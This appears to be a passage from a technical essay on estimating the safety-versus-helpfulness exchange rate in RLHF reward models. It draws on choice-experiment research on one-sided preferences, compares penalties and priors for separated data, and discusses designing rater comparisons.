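To learn whether a rater always puts safety first, developers need several answers from the same person and a record of what that person could have gained in each pair by giving up safety. Choice experiments provide both. In these surveys, people choose between options described by a few attributes, such as the time and cost of a journey, and the researcher sets the level of every attribute. Economists who study health care, transport and the environment fit logit models to the answers, much as developers fit reward models to preference pairs. They usually express trade-offs between attributes in money, as the *willingness to pay* for an attribute, which is its weight divided by the weight on cost.

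Some respondents always choose the option that is best on one attribute. Choice researchers call these answers lexicographic and have long disagreed about what the answers mean and how to handle the respondents who give them.

### How many people do this?

Scott (2002), in *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, studied what parents of children under 13 wanted from family doctors at night and at weekends. Of 3,891 respondents, 58% always chose according to whether the doctor seemed to listen, 10% according to waiting time and 7% according to whether they could see a doctor from their own practice. However, some of these people did not rank that attribute most important, and Scott put the overall share with dominant preferences at 45%.

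Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, analysed three Norwegian travel surveys. Respondents made six or nine choices between two trips, then moved on to another set of choices with some new attributes. In each set, 21% to 41% of respondents chose by a single attribute throughout.

In *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) reanalysed four datasets. Most people in the Danish dataset chose eight times between a cheaper and a faster route. In South Yorkshire, car and bus users chose 12 times between their current transport and a new tram. Drivers in two Australian surveys chose 16 times between a recent trip and two alternatives with different tolls, running costs and delays.

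These studies inferred the single attribute from the choices. Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006), in *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked people directly. Interviewers had 600 Irish adults choose between programmes to improve wildlife habitats, rivers and lakes, hedgerows and pastures, costing €15 to €80 a year in taxes. They then asked everyone except the 36 people who always chose no action which attributes they had considered. Of the 564 asked, 19% named only one attribute and 64% named all five.

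The most common single attribute in each survey was as follows, with only one set of choices shown for each Norwegian survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Attribute | Share choosing by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-hours doctors | 3,891 | Doctor seems to listen | 58% |
| Norwegian motorists, first set | 313 | Travel time | 22% |
| Oslo public transport, first set | 778 | Price | 24% |
| Tønsberg car users | 423 | Parking fee | 38% |
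| Danish routes | 2,197 | Cost | 16% |
| South Yorkshire tram | 296 | Cost | 25% |
| Australia 1, commuters / others | 243 / 223 | Toll | 12% / 22% |
| Australia 2, commuters / others | 304 / 269 | Toll | 41% / 48% |
| Irish landscapes (self-reported) | 564 | Rivers and lakes | 11% |

These shares depend heavily on the questionnaire. Someone who weighs cost against time, and picks the cheaper route 75% of the time, has a 42% chance of picking it every time in three choices, 10% in eight and 1% in 16. Hess and colleagues therefore expect longer surveys to contain fewer respondents who always favour one attribute. But the second Australian survey had two to four times the first's share of people who always took the lowest toll, although both asked 16 questions. Hess and colleagues suggest that drivers in the second area had less experience of toll roads.

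Even in a designed survey, it can be unclear which attribute a person is using. Among the non-commuters in the second Australian survey, the shares choosing by each of five attributes add up to 103%, although nearly half chose by none of them. Many people must therefore be counted under more than one attribute. About 21% always kept their recent trip, and if that trip had both the lowest toll and the most predictable journey time, their choices would be consistent with using either attribute. Someone who always takes the lowest toll may also trade time against running costs when two options tie on the toll, as in the limiting model.

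### How much do one-sided answers change the estimates?

Suppose a faster route saves 10 minutes and costs 5 kroner more. Leaving noise aside, a person who takes it values an hour at 30 kroner or more, and a person who refuses it at 30 kroner or less. Hess and colleagues use a series of such choices to bracket each respondent's value of time. But someone who always takes the cheaper route reveals only an upper limit, equal to the lowest rate in the survey, and someone who always takes the faster one reveals only a lower limit.

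They then fitted one logit model to the Danish data with and without these people.

| Respondents included | Number | Value of an hour (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,197 | 37.9 |
| All except those who always chose the cheapest | 1,848 | 56.1 |
| All except those who always chose the fastest | 2,072 | 28.3 |
| All except both groups | 1,723 | 44.2 |

The highest estimate is twice the lowest. With only two attributes, the direction of each change is easy to predict, since leaving out the people who care most about money raises the estimated value of time. The direction is harder to predict with more attributes. When Hess and colleagues removed the South Yorkshire respondents who always chose the cheapest option, the estimated value of an hour in the car rose from £4.82 to £9.27 for car users, but the value of an hour on the bus fell from £0.96 to £0.83 for bus users.

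Campbell and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis. In a second version of their model, they set an attribute's weight to zero for each person who reported ignoring it. Average willingness to pay for a large improvement in rivers and lakes fell from €548 a year to €242, and the averages for all the other improvements also fell by more than half. The main reason is probably that 31% of respondents had ignored cost. The first version treated them as if they had weighed cost and found it unimportant, which made the cost weight too small for everyone else. The cost weight more than doubled in the second version.

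The lower figure mostly describes the people who did consider cost. Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2007), in *Incorporating discontinuous preferences into the analysis of discrete choice experiments*, point out that a person who ignores cost in a survey probably still cares about money, but the amounts in the survey did not affect that person's choices. The highest amount was €80, so even €242 extrapolates to three times what anyone had to consider paying.

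### Refusal, shortcut or too small an offer?

Killi and colleagues, following Carlsson and Martinsson, consider three explanations for one-sided answers.

A respondent who decides on a single attribute may be unwilling to trade it for any improvement in the others. Researchers have associated such refusals with basic needs and environmental goods. Hess and colleagues add that some refusals may be political. An opponent of road tolls might reject every toll road in a survey to try to influence policy, but still use one if it opened.

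Respondents may also decide on a single attribute as a shortcut, because comparing several takes effort. Someone who is bored or confused may look only at the attribute that seems most important. With more thought, the same person might have traded it off against the others.

A respondent may also be weighing time against cost but never see a slower route cheap enough to choose. Someone who would pay 100 kroner to save an hour will choose the faster route every time if it never costs more than 60 kroner extra per hour saved.

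Killi and colleagues note that when people take shortcuts, researchers overestimate the value of the attribute, because it matters more in the answers than it does to the person. When the offers are too small, researchers risk underestimating it instead. For example, a person who would pay 100 kroner an hour and a person who would pay 1,000 give the same answers if the offers stop at 60.

The most direct test is to offer more compensation, which will eventually make an ordinary trader switch but not a person who refuses to trade. Killi and colleagues cite four earlier studies as evidence that larger offers can persuade more people to trade. But someone taking a shortcut may not notice the better offer, so this test alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from a refusal. Killi and colleagues suggest also varying the complexity of the questions between randomly chosen groups, since simpler questions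 should reduce shortcuts without affecting ordinary traders or people who refuse to trade.

The surveys by Killi and colleagues did neither, so they looked for indirect evidence. Among the motorists, 77% of one-sided answers came from people who had earlier called the difference between the best and worst levels of that attribute "very important", compared with 42% for other answers. Drivers with higher incomes were more likely to choose by travel time alone, and public transport users with lower incomes by price alone. One-sided answers did not become more common towards the end of the surveys, as they should if people were getting tired. They conclude that most of these respondents had strong preferences and received offers too small to outweigh them.

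This evidence shows that people chose by attributes they cared about, but people taking a sensible shortcut would do the same. For example, a well-paid commuter who wants to save effort will probably look at travel time and ignore the fare. One-sided answers were not linked to reported difficulty in choosing, which is better evidence against shortcuts, although it concerns only the motorists.

The Oslo data provide evidence against a fixed refusal to pay. In the three sets of questions, 24%, 14% and 14% of respondents always chose the lowest price, but only 6% did so in all three. A person who would never pay for a better journey should have chosen the lowest price throughout. Most respondents who always chose it in one set seem to have accepted a higher price in another, where the other attributes were different.

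Respondents' explanations often don't match their choices. Only 36% of the motorists who chose by one attribute said that a single attribute had been decisive, and in Oslo only 10% did. Of the motorists whose choices showed trade-offs, 12% said that only one attribute had mattered. Surveys that rely on self-reports, like the Irish one, may therefore identify different people from those that rely on choices. People may also invent reasons afterwards. To observe reasoning as it happens, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle had respondents think aloud during a choice experiment in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, and compared what they said with the standard statistical tests for such behaviour.

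### Should researchers delete these respondents?

Some researchers remove respondents whose choices always follow one attribute before fitting the model. The argument for this is that a logit model assumes people make trade-offs, so it makes little sense to fit it to people who made none. If these respondents were taking shortcuts, removing them also removes the error their answers would cause.

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, recommend caution in deleting responses that appear irrational. They argue that deletion may remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power, and that random utility models may be able to accommodate these responses.

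Rouwendal and Blaeij (2004), in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, tested how far a logit model can account for one-sided answers. The model predicts that some ordinary traders will give such answers by chance, but the data contained many more one-sided respondents than it predicted. The Danish survey suggests a similar excess. If people had a 60% chance of choosing the cheaper route each time, fewer than 3% would choose it in all of seven or eight questions, whereas 16% did. People who value time at less than the lowest rate in the survey would also produce this excess, since the calculation gives everyone the same weights. The excess therefore doesn't prove that anyone refused to trade time for money. Rouwendal and Blaeij extended their model to include differences in people's weights and separate classes of lexicographic respondents.

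Fitting a single model to everyone also has a drawback. Brown, Dickinson and Paskewitz (2016), in *Partially observable latent class analysis (POLCA)*, explain that a logit model has no finite estimate when fitted to one person who always avoids an option, but that pooling this person with a broad sample usually hides the problem. The pooled estimate is finite but may not describe anyone, as with the strict and flexible raters in the previous section.

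Better model fit is a poor reason to exclude respondents. Hess and colleagues removed everyone from a Danish sample who gave one-sided or contradictory answers, or always picked the option in the same position, which left 545 of 2,197 people. Their measure of fit rose from 0.04 to 0.21, as expected when the people removed are those whose answers the model predicts worst. The estimated value of an hour was 37.2 kroner, almost the same as for the full sample, which they regard as a coincidence. They also report that the exclusions hardly changed the sample's demographic make-up, but this does not show that the remaining people have the same preferences as those removed.

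Deleting one-sided respondents changes whose preferences the model describes. In the Danish survey, removing both groups tends to remove the people with the lowest and highest values of time. Most of those who remain have values within the range the designers offered, so a different range would have left different people.

It can also bias the estimate when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose all raters have a safety weight of 2 and a helpfulness weight of 1 per point, so their exchange rate is 2. Each judges three pairs in which the unsafe response is one point more helpful. The safe response wins each pair with probability $\sigma(2-1) \approx 0.73$, so 39% of raters choose it all three times. If an analyst deletes these raters, the safe response wins only 56% of the remaining comparisons:

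$$\frac{0.731 - 0.731^3}{1 - 0.731^3} \approx 0.559, \qquad \log\frac{0.559}{0.441} \approx 0.24.$$

Pairs tied on safety would show that the helpfulness weight is still 1, so the estimated safety weight is 1.24 instead of 2. The estimate is too low because the analyst deleted raters who happened to choose the safer response every time and kept those who happened to choose an unsafe one. With 16 such pairs per rater, deletion would remove fewer than 1% of raters and the estimate would be 1.99.

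If some raters really refuse to trade, a long series of comparisons could identify them fairly reliably, but removing them would still be a decision about whose values count. In the earlier example, 60% of raters always chose the safe response and 40% had an exchange rate of 2. Without the first group, the fitted rate would be 2. A language model trained on that reward would give up safety for a little over two points of helpfulness, a trade that most of the original raters would reject.

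### What carries over to people comparing AI responses?

The same reasoning about bounds applies here, since raters who always choose the safe response leave the exchange rate without an upper limit. The three explanations also remain possible, and they imply opposite errors. Deleting a rater who used a shortcut could improve the estimate, but deleting one who never received a large enough offer would make it worse.

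The percentages do not apply to reward models, because they depend on the attributes, their ranges and the number of questions. Readers also cannot infer from the Danish or Irish results how much a reward model's exchange rate would change if developers treated one-sided raters differently.

Developers also have less control over what raters see. A transport researcher can vary time and cost independently and knows the exact time and cost of each option. The responses in a preference dataset usually come from language models, so safety may vary together with length, tone and stock refusal phrases. Helpfulness has no natural unit like minutes or kroner, so developers must estimate it before even a lower limit on the exchange rate is meaningful.

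Each rater may also see very few pairs in which safety and helpfulness conflict. With only two or three, many raters who do trade one for the other will look as if they never do. Those pairs may also come from unrelated prompts, whereas each Danish traveller chose repeatedly between versions of the same journey. A rater could reasonably accept a small risk when the question is about medication but not when it is about explosives.

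Travellers in these surveys also say what they would choose for themselves, whereas raters judge responses on behalf of other people and may be following instructions. If the guidelines require raters to reject anything unsafe, unanimous choices show that they followed the guidelines, but little about how they themselves would trade safety for helpfulness.

Offering more compensation is also harder for a developer than for a transport researcher, who can change a number on the screen. The developer needs an unsafe response that is much more helpful than the safe one, and the language models that supply the responses may rarely produce such a pair.

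## Which penalties and priors give a finite answer, and what do they assume?

If developers can't find unsafe responses helpful enough to tempt a strict rater, they can still get a finite safety weight from their existing data. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the weights become extreme from the log-likelihood. Bayesians get the same estimate by adding the logarithm of a prior density, which describes how plausible each weight was before the choices were seen. Both methods give the fit a maximum at finite weights, but in a separated dataset its position depends heavily on the penalty or prior.

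### Firth's penalty

Firth (1993) proposed maximising

$$\ell(w) + \tfrac12 \log |I(w)|, \qquad I(w) = \sum_i \sigma(w^\top d_i)\,\sigma(-w^\top d_i)\, d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $I(w)$ is the Fisher information matrix and $|I(w)|$ its determinant. The added term is the logarithm of a standard prior, the Jeffreys prior.

Kosmidis and Firth prove that the resulting estimates are finite for every dataset with a full-rank design. Suppose the weights go to infinity in some direction. If a pair's score difference also goes to infinity, its contribution to the information matrix $I(w)$ vanishes, because $\sigma(t)\sigma(-t)$ tends to zero. The other pairs' score differences stay finite, so their feature differences must be orthogonal to that direction and can't span the feature space. The determinant $|I(w)|$ therefore tends to zero, and its logarithm to minus infinity. Since the log-likelihood is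 never above zero, the penalized log-likelihood also tends to minus infinity, so its maximum must be at finite weights. The proof also works for the Gaussian curve in Thurstone's model, and for any positive multiple of the log-determinant.

The multiple of one half has a separate justification. In logistic regression, maximum likelihood tends to exaggerate the weights in small samples, and this choice removes the leading term of that bias.

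The penalty can be understood as adding invented data. If raters judge one pair $n$ times and always pick the same winner, it adds half a win and half a loss. The fitted score gap is then $\log(2n+1)$, which is 1.10 after one win and 5.30 after a hundred. In larger models, each pair's share of the invented wins and losses depends on its leverage, a measure of how strongly it influences the fit. The leverages add up to the number of weights.

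The eighty-pair example has two weights, so Firth's method adds one win and one loss in total. About half of the added loss goes to the 40 pairs in which the safe response always won. This invented loss, which no rater expressed, keeps the safety weight finite. The safety weight is 4.86 and the helpfulness weight is 1.06, for an exchange rate of 4.6. Earlier, one real dissent gave a safety weight of 4.18.

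Kosmidis and Firth applied Firth's penalty to the basketball results in which Philadelphia had lost every game. Maximum likelihood gives Philadelphia an infinite score, so they had to leave the team off their plot comparing the two methods. Firth's penalty gives it a finite score and standard error. By the last step of their fitting algorithm, the team's loss to Indiana counts as 0.046 wins in 1.131 games.

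Kosmidis and Firth point out that the finite standard error can give misleading confidence intervals. A given design can produce only finitely many datasets, so the estimate has a maximum, and the usual intervals never cover a true weight that is large enough. In the eighty-pair example, the standard error of the safety weight is 1.47, and the 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 7.7. If the true weight were 10, raters would choose the safe response all 40 times in 99.7% of samples, and the interval reported from those samples would exclude the true weight. The profile interval from the likelihood alone had no upper limit.

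Firth's penalty is also undefined for a typical reward model, because the model has more weights than there are preference pairs, which makes the information matrix singular everywhere. Li and Xu add that the penalised loss is generally non-convex, so a fitting algorithm may stop at the wrong optimum.

### An estimate with the wrong sign

Firth's method can even return a negative weight for a feature that never lost. Suppose that in 1,000 equally safe pairs the response that is one point more helpful wins 999 times. In another 50 pairs one response is both safe and one point more helpful, and it wins every time. Maximum likelihood gives safety an infinite positive weight. Firth's method adds half a win and half a loss to each group, which makes the odds 666 to 1 in the first group and 101 to 1 in the second. Being safe appears to reduce the odds of winning, and the safety weight is

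$$\log 101 - \log 666 \approx -1.89.$$

This problem is best known from studies of rare events such as wars, where the model's intercept has the role that helpfulness has here. With enough data, the reversed estimate can even be statistically significant.

The best defence is that such data contain almost no information about the sign. If safety had no effect, 50 wins out of 50 would still have a probability of 95%. The standard error of the reversed weight is about 1.65, so a careful analyst would not conclude that raters dislike safety. The reversal also requires conditions that are unusual in preference data. When $n$ unanimous pairs combine safety with a one-point lead in helpfulness, the sign reverses only if $2n+1$ is smaller than the odds that a response with the same lead beats an equally safe one. If it wins 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and two unanimous pairs are enough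 to keep the sign positive.

Developers can rule out a reversal by using a separate prior for each weight, symmetric around zero and highest there. If a feature never loses a comparison, flipping the sign of a negative weight can only improve the likelihood and doesn't change the prior density, so the best estimate is never negative.

### Weight decay, Cauchy priors and smoothed labels

Machine-learning developers more often use a squared penalty, known as weight decay (some optimisers apply it in a slightly different form):

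$$\ell(w) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k w_k^2.$$

The squared penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$ corresponds to a normal prior on each weight with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. A Cauchy prior has much heavier tails and gives the penalty $\sum_k \log(1 + w_k^2/c^2)$. A common default is $c = 2.5$, with the features first rescaled to a comparable spread. The squared penalty's pull toward zero grows in proportion to the weight, while the Cauchy penalty's pull eventually weakens, so the Cauchy prior can allow large weights when the evidence for them is strong.

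Label smoothing changes the data instead. It treats each recorded choice as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the loss on a pair with score gap $g$ becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g).$$

Its minimum is at $g = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, however often the pair was won.

Hierarchical Bayes, which choice researchers prefer, gives each rater $j$ a separate weight vector $w_j$ and assumes that these vectors follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The probability of one rater's choices is then

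$$\int \prod_i \sigma(w^\top z_{ij})\, N(w;\mu,\Sigma)\, dw,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the feature difference between the chosen and rejected responses in that rater's pair $i$. The model learns $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from everyone, so a rater with one-sided answers moves towards the other raters instead of towards zero.

The table gives the score gap each method assigns between two items when one has won all $n$ of their comparisons and a single weight determines the gap. The hierarchical row gives the most probable gap for one rater from a population with a mean gap of 2 and a variance of 1.

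| Method | Condition for the gap $g$ | $n=1$ | $n=10$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | $g = \log(2n+1)$ | 1.10 | 3.04 | 5.30 |
| Squared, $\lambda = 1$ | $n\,\sigma(-g) = \lambda g$ | 0.40 | 1.63 | 3.36 |
| Squared, $\lambda = 0.1$ | $n\,\sigma(-g) = \lambda g$ | 1.63 | 3.36 | 5.25 |
| Cauchy, $c = 2.5$ | $n\,\sigma(-g) = 2g/(c^2+g^2)$ | 0.98 | 3.21 | 5.84 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | $n\,\sigma(-g) = g - 2$ | 2.11 | 2.66 | 3.93 |
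| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $g = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Label smoothing is the only method here whose effect doesn't fade as evidence accumulates. It assumes a fixed rate of mistakes, so at a rate of 10% it treats a hundred unanimous choices as if they included ten mistakes. Educational assessors use a version whose effect does fade, which *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes as the most common penalty for ranking pupils' work from paired comparisons. It keeps the number of wins for an item with $m$ comparisons between $\varepsilon$ and $m - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 by default. Its effect fades because the correction is the same number of wins however many comparisons there are.

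Hamilton and Tawn tested this penalty and three others, including Firth's, on simulated assessments of 100 items. With random pairings, all four substantially reduced the bias of maximum likelihood. When the schedule paired items with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, only one did. That penalty gives every item a small fraction of a win and a loss against every other item, including those it was never compared with. The common penalty depends on an item's observed win rate and vanishes at one half, and pairing items with similar records pushes win rates towards one half. A developer who selects close comparisons to learn more from each one therefore can't assume that a penalty tested on random pairs will still work.

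Some developers penalise the scores instead of the weights. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) describe a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$ over all responses as standard in RLHF. They show that, under this penalty, each response's observed average win rate exceeds its predicted rate by an amount proportional to its score. A response that always wins therefore gets a predicted rate below 1 and a finite score. But in RLHF each new pair usually brings two new responses, so the total penalty grows with the dataset. If every response has a free score and appears in one pair, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives every winner a lead of 2.13, however many pairs the developers collect. Like identity preference optimisation, the penalty sets a target lead that isn't based on a measurement of how strong the preference was.

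### The same eighty pairs under different penalties

In the eighty-pair example, a squared penalty on the safety weight alone means maximising $\ell(s,h) - \frac{\lambda}{2}s^2$. Once $s$ is fairly large, the solution satisfies

$$s\,e^{s} \approx \frac{66.7}{\lambda},$$

so each tenfold reduction in $\lambda$ adds about 2 to the safety weight. The Cauchy rows below also penalise only safety, while label smoothing applies to all eighty labels.

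| Method | Safety weight | Helpfulness weight | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.86 | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| Squared, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.6 |
| Squared, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 6.87 | 1.09 | 6.3 |
| Firth | 4.86 | 1.06 | 4.6 |
| Cauchy, $c = 2.5$ | 5.34 | 1.07 | 5.0 |
| Cauchy, $c = 10$ | 6.58 | 1.09 | 6.0 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 2.34 | 0.62 | 3.8 |
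| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 5.05 | 1.03 | 4.9 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | 7.41 | 1.09 | 6.8 |

All nine models predict the same winner in each of the three kinds of pair that raters saw. Their predictions differ once the unsafe response leads by more than it did in the data. With a lead of five points, the unsafe response scores higher under $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and the safe one scores higher under $\lambda = 0.01$. As $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the safety weight more than doubles and the exchange rate nearly doubles. Li and Xu state that in a separated dataset, the strength of the regulariser mostly determines how large the estimate is in the diverging direction. Restricting the weights to a bounded set doesn't avoid this, because the diverging weight goes to the boundary.

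Firth's method and the squared penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ agree closely here, but only by coincidence. When the safety weight $s$ is large, Firth's penalty has a slope of about 0.5. The squared penalty has a slope of $\lambda s$, which is 0.49 at $s = 4.86$.

A squared penalty also depends on the features' units. If developers record safety as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, the same preferences need a safety weight one tenth as large, and the penalty on that weight falls to a hundredth of what it was. This has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 in the table, which raises the exchange rate from 3.3 to 6.3. Firth's estimates don't have this problem, because rescaling a feature only multiplies the determinant by a constant.

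Developers normally choose $\lambda$ by checking predictions on held-out comparisons. As with early stopping, this fails if the safer response also wins every held-out comparison. If $\lambda$ applies only to safety, the best value is the smallest one the developer allows. If all the weights share one $\lambda$, the check gives a positive value, but that value mostly reflects how noisy the judgements of helpfulness are. The exchange rate then depends on how consistently raters compare two safe responses, which has no obvious connection to how much helpfulness they would give up for safety.

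### Borrowing from other raters

Hierarchical Bayes arguably learns more from data, because it uses other people's choices as evidence about what a one-sided rater might do. Kessels, Jones and Goos (2019), in *Using Firth’s method for model estimation and market segmentation*, compared it with Firth's method on a survey about employee pay. Each of the 448 respondents made 12 choices among three packages that differed in salary increase, bonus, extra holiday and flexible working. Each attribute had three levels, so a model of one person's preferences has eight weights.

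Firth's method and maximum likelihood gave nearly identical weights when fitted to all respondents together. When fitted to each respondent separately, maximum likelihood failed for 386 of the 448 (86%) because their choices were separated. Most of these respondents may still have been willing to make trade-offs, since eight weights can often fit 12 choices perfectly. Firth's method returned finite weights for all 448.

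Kessels and colleagues then measured how often each model correctly predicted a person's choice, first on the choices used for fitting and then on held-out choices.

| Method | All 12 choices used for fitting | 4 held out | 1 held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Firth, person by person | 93% | 61% | 67% |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 82% | 67% | 70% |

With only eight choices per person, individual models fitted with Firth's method predicted new choices no better than a single model for everyone. Hierarchical Bayes predicted better because it supplemented each person's data with other people's choices. The difference between Firth's method and hierarchical Bayes shrank as the number of choices per person rose. RLHF raters may see only a handful of pairs in which safety and helpfulness conflict, which favours the hierarchical approach.

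In a simulation in the same work, the variance of Firth's estimates increased as respondents made more choices relative to the number of weights, a result that Kessels and colleagues call counterintuitive. With few choices, nearly every simulated respondent's data were separated (over 95% in the smallest designs), so the penalty probably set the size of the estimates and kept them from varying much. The estimates based on few choices were also less accurate.

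Hierarchical Bayes assumes that everyone's weights come from one bell-shaped population. Kessels and colleagues tested this by simulating markets with two equal-sized groups of respondents. In 21 of 96 scenarios, the hierarchical estimates put everyone into a single group, which Firth's estimates never did. Firth's method recovered the groups better when there were many choices per person and large groups, and the hierarchical model did better with few choices and small groups. Their hierarchical model used a single normal distribution, and a mixture of several might have done better.

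The single-population assumption is risky if some raters never trade safety and others do. The model would pull the strict raters towards the flexible ones and describe both groups as moderately strict. It also can't supply an upper limit on the safety weight if nobody in the sample ever chose an unsafe response, because that limit comes from raters who did. The prior on the population mean then determines how large the estimate is. Kessels and colleagues used a normal prior with variance 1,000, a conventional way to express ignorance. If every rater always chose the safe response and raters differed little, that prior would put the average safety weight above 25, which implies odds of more than 70 billion to one in favour of the safe response when two responses are equally helpful.

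### Keeping every reward that fits

A developer can also decline to pick one reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the rewards consistent with the feedback into a set $\mathcal R$. They then choose the action, policy or estimate $x$ that does best against the least favourable member:

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal R}\ L(r, x),$$

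where $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if the true reward is $r$. The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the decision at hand. A large set does no harm if all its members recommend roughly the same choice.

In their worked example, Alice assigns values to three kinds of object along a road, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers the policy of always moving right to that of always moving left. The true difference is 0.39. The rewards consistent with six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy she prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, and its error is at most half the width of the range, 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary consistent reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

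The guarantee depends on Lazzati and Metelli's assumption that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. In the eighty-pair example, suppose a developer treats the 75% win rate between equally safe responses as exact and each unanimous result as an inequality. Every exchange rate of 1 or more is then consistent with the choices. If an unsafe response leads by $k$ points of helpfulness, choosing the safe one loses at most $k-1$ points of value. Choosing the unsafe one loses $\rho - k$ points when the true rate is $\rho$, and this loss has no upper limit. The robust choice is therefore always the safe response, however large the lead.

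If the developer caps the exchange rate at $R$, the robust choice switches to the unsafe response once its lead exceeds $(R+1)/2$ points. A cap of 10 puts the switch at 5.5 points and a cap of 15 puts it at 8. The cap now plays the role of $\lambda$, but in units that a developer can discuss with colleagues.

Worst-case reasoning can also lead to odd behaviour. With a cap of 10 and a lead of four points, always choosing the safe response risks losing three points, while always choosing the unsafe one risks losing six. Choosing the unsafe response a third of the time risks an average loss of only two points, so it is the robust policy if the model may randomise. Few developers would want this behaviour, and few raters would say they had asked for it.

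Fisch and colleagues' distillation method applies a similar idea at scale by training a language model against the worst of several reward models. Its protection depends on how varied those models are. If they share a training procedure that stops at similar safety weights, none of them will have the much larger weights that fit the choices equally well. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no satisfactory robust solution because the worst-case loss is too large, and that the developer must then collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

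## Which questions to raters would reveal the missing exchange rate?

More feedback helps only if the new questions differ from the ones raters have already answered unanimously. Repeating the eighty pairs can't put an upper limit on the exchange rate, because giving up safety in those pairs never gained more than one point of helpfulness. Developers can instead give raters harder choices, or ask them to do more than pick the better response.

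### How much one comparison teaches

Suppose raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$. As a function of the score gap, the log-likelihood of one answer has slope $1-p$ if $y_1$ wins and $-p$ if it loses. The average squared slope is the Fisher information that one answer carries about the gap:

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

With $n$ answers to the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. A hundred answers to an evenly split pair give a standard error of 0.2. If one response wins 99% of the time, matching that precision takes about 2,500 answers.

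How much an answer reveals about the weights also depends on how the two responses differ. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the same information matrix as Firth's penalty, in which each pair contributes $p(1-p)\,dd^\top$, and conclude that a good comparison combines a large feature difference with an uncertain outcome. They compare a pair with a near-certain outcome to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's strength.

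### Twenty harder pairs

Add 20 pairs to the original 80. In each new pair the unsafe response is four points more helpful, and raters choose it 8 times out of 20. The log-likelihood gains the terms

$$12\log\sigma(s-4h) + 8\log\sigma(4h-s),$$

and the safety weight becomes finite. If the helpfulness weight stayed at its old value of 1.10, a 60% win rate for the safe response would put the safety weight at $4\times1.10+\log(12/8) \approx 4.80$. Fitting all 100 pairs together gives 5.43 for safety and 1.24 for helpfulness, because slightly larger weights also explain the 40 unanimous choices better. The exchange rate is about 4.4 either way. Its 95% profile interval, which used to run from 2.8 to infinity, now runs from about 3.7 to 5.5.

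The next table uses these fitted weights to show how the information about safety depends on the helpfulness lead of the unsafe response.

| Lead of the unsafe response | Safe response wins | Information, relative to a one-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 98.5% | 1 |
| 2 points | 95% | 3 |
| 3 points | 85% | 9 |
| 4 points | 62% | 16 |
| 5 points | 32% | 15 |
| 6 points | 12% | 7 |
| 9 points | 0.3% | 0.2 |

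A new pair provides 16 times as much information about the safety weight as an old pair with a one-point sacrifice. With weights of 4.80 and 1.10, it would provide ten times as much. The most informative lead equals the exchange rate, which the developer doesn't know in advance, so a sensible procedure is to start with a modest lead and increase it until raters begin to disagree.

The new pairs measure only $s-4h$, so the developer still needs the pairs tied on safety to learn $h$. The fit also assumes that helpfulness counts linearly, so that a four-point lead is worth four times a one-point lead. If returns diminish and a four-point lead is worth only three times a one-point lead, the same answers give a safety weight of 4.6 and an exchange rate of 3.4 one-point steps. Even without assuming linearity, the developer can conclude that safety is worth slightly more to these raters than a four-point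 lead in helpfulness, because a narrow majority chose the safe response against that lead.

### What designers of choice experiments do

Choice researchers try to offer options of nearly equal appeal, which keeps $p(1-p)$ large, but they do this only up to a point. Two almost identical responses also split raters evenly, but their feature difference is close to zero, so comparing them gives almost no information about the weights. A D-optimal design instead maximises the determinant of the information matrix. The determinant is zero if every pair measures the same combination of weights, and it grows as the pairs provide more information about the weights in all directions.

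Dividing the dominant feature into levels also helps. Suppose a developer sorts responses into safe, borderline and harmful, and raters split evenly between a safe response and a borderline one that is two points more helpful. Suppose they also split evenly between a borderline response and a harmful one that is three points more helpful. Moving from harmful to safe is then worth five points of helpfulness, and no rater had to compare responses five points apart. This assumes that score differences add up, and it fails if raters reject even borderline responses however helpful they are.

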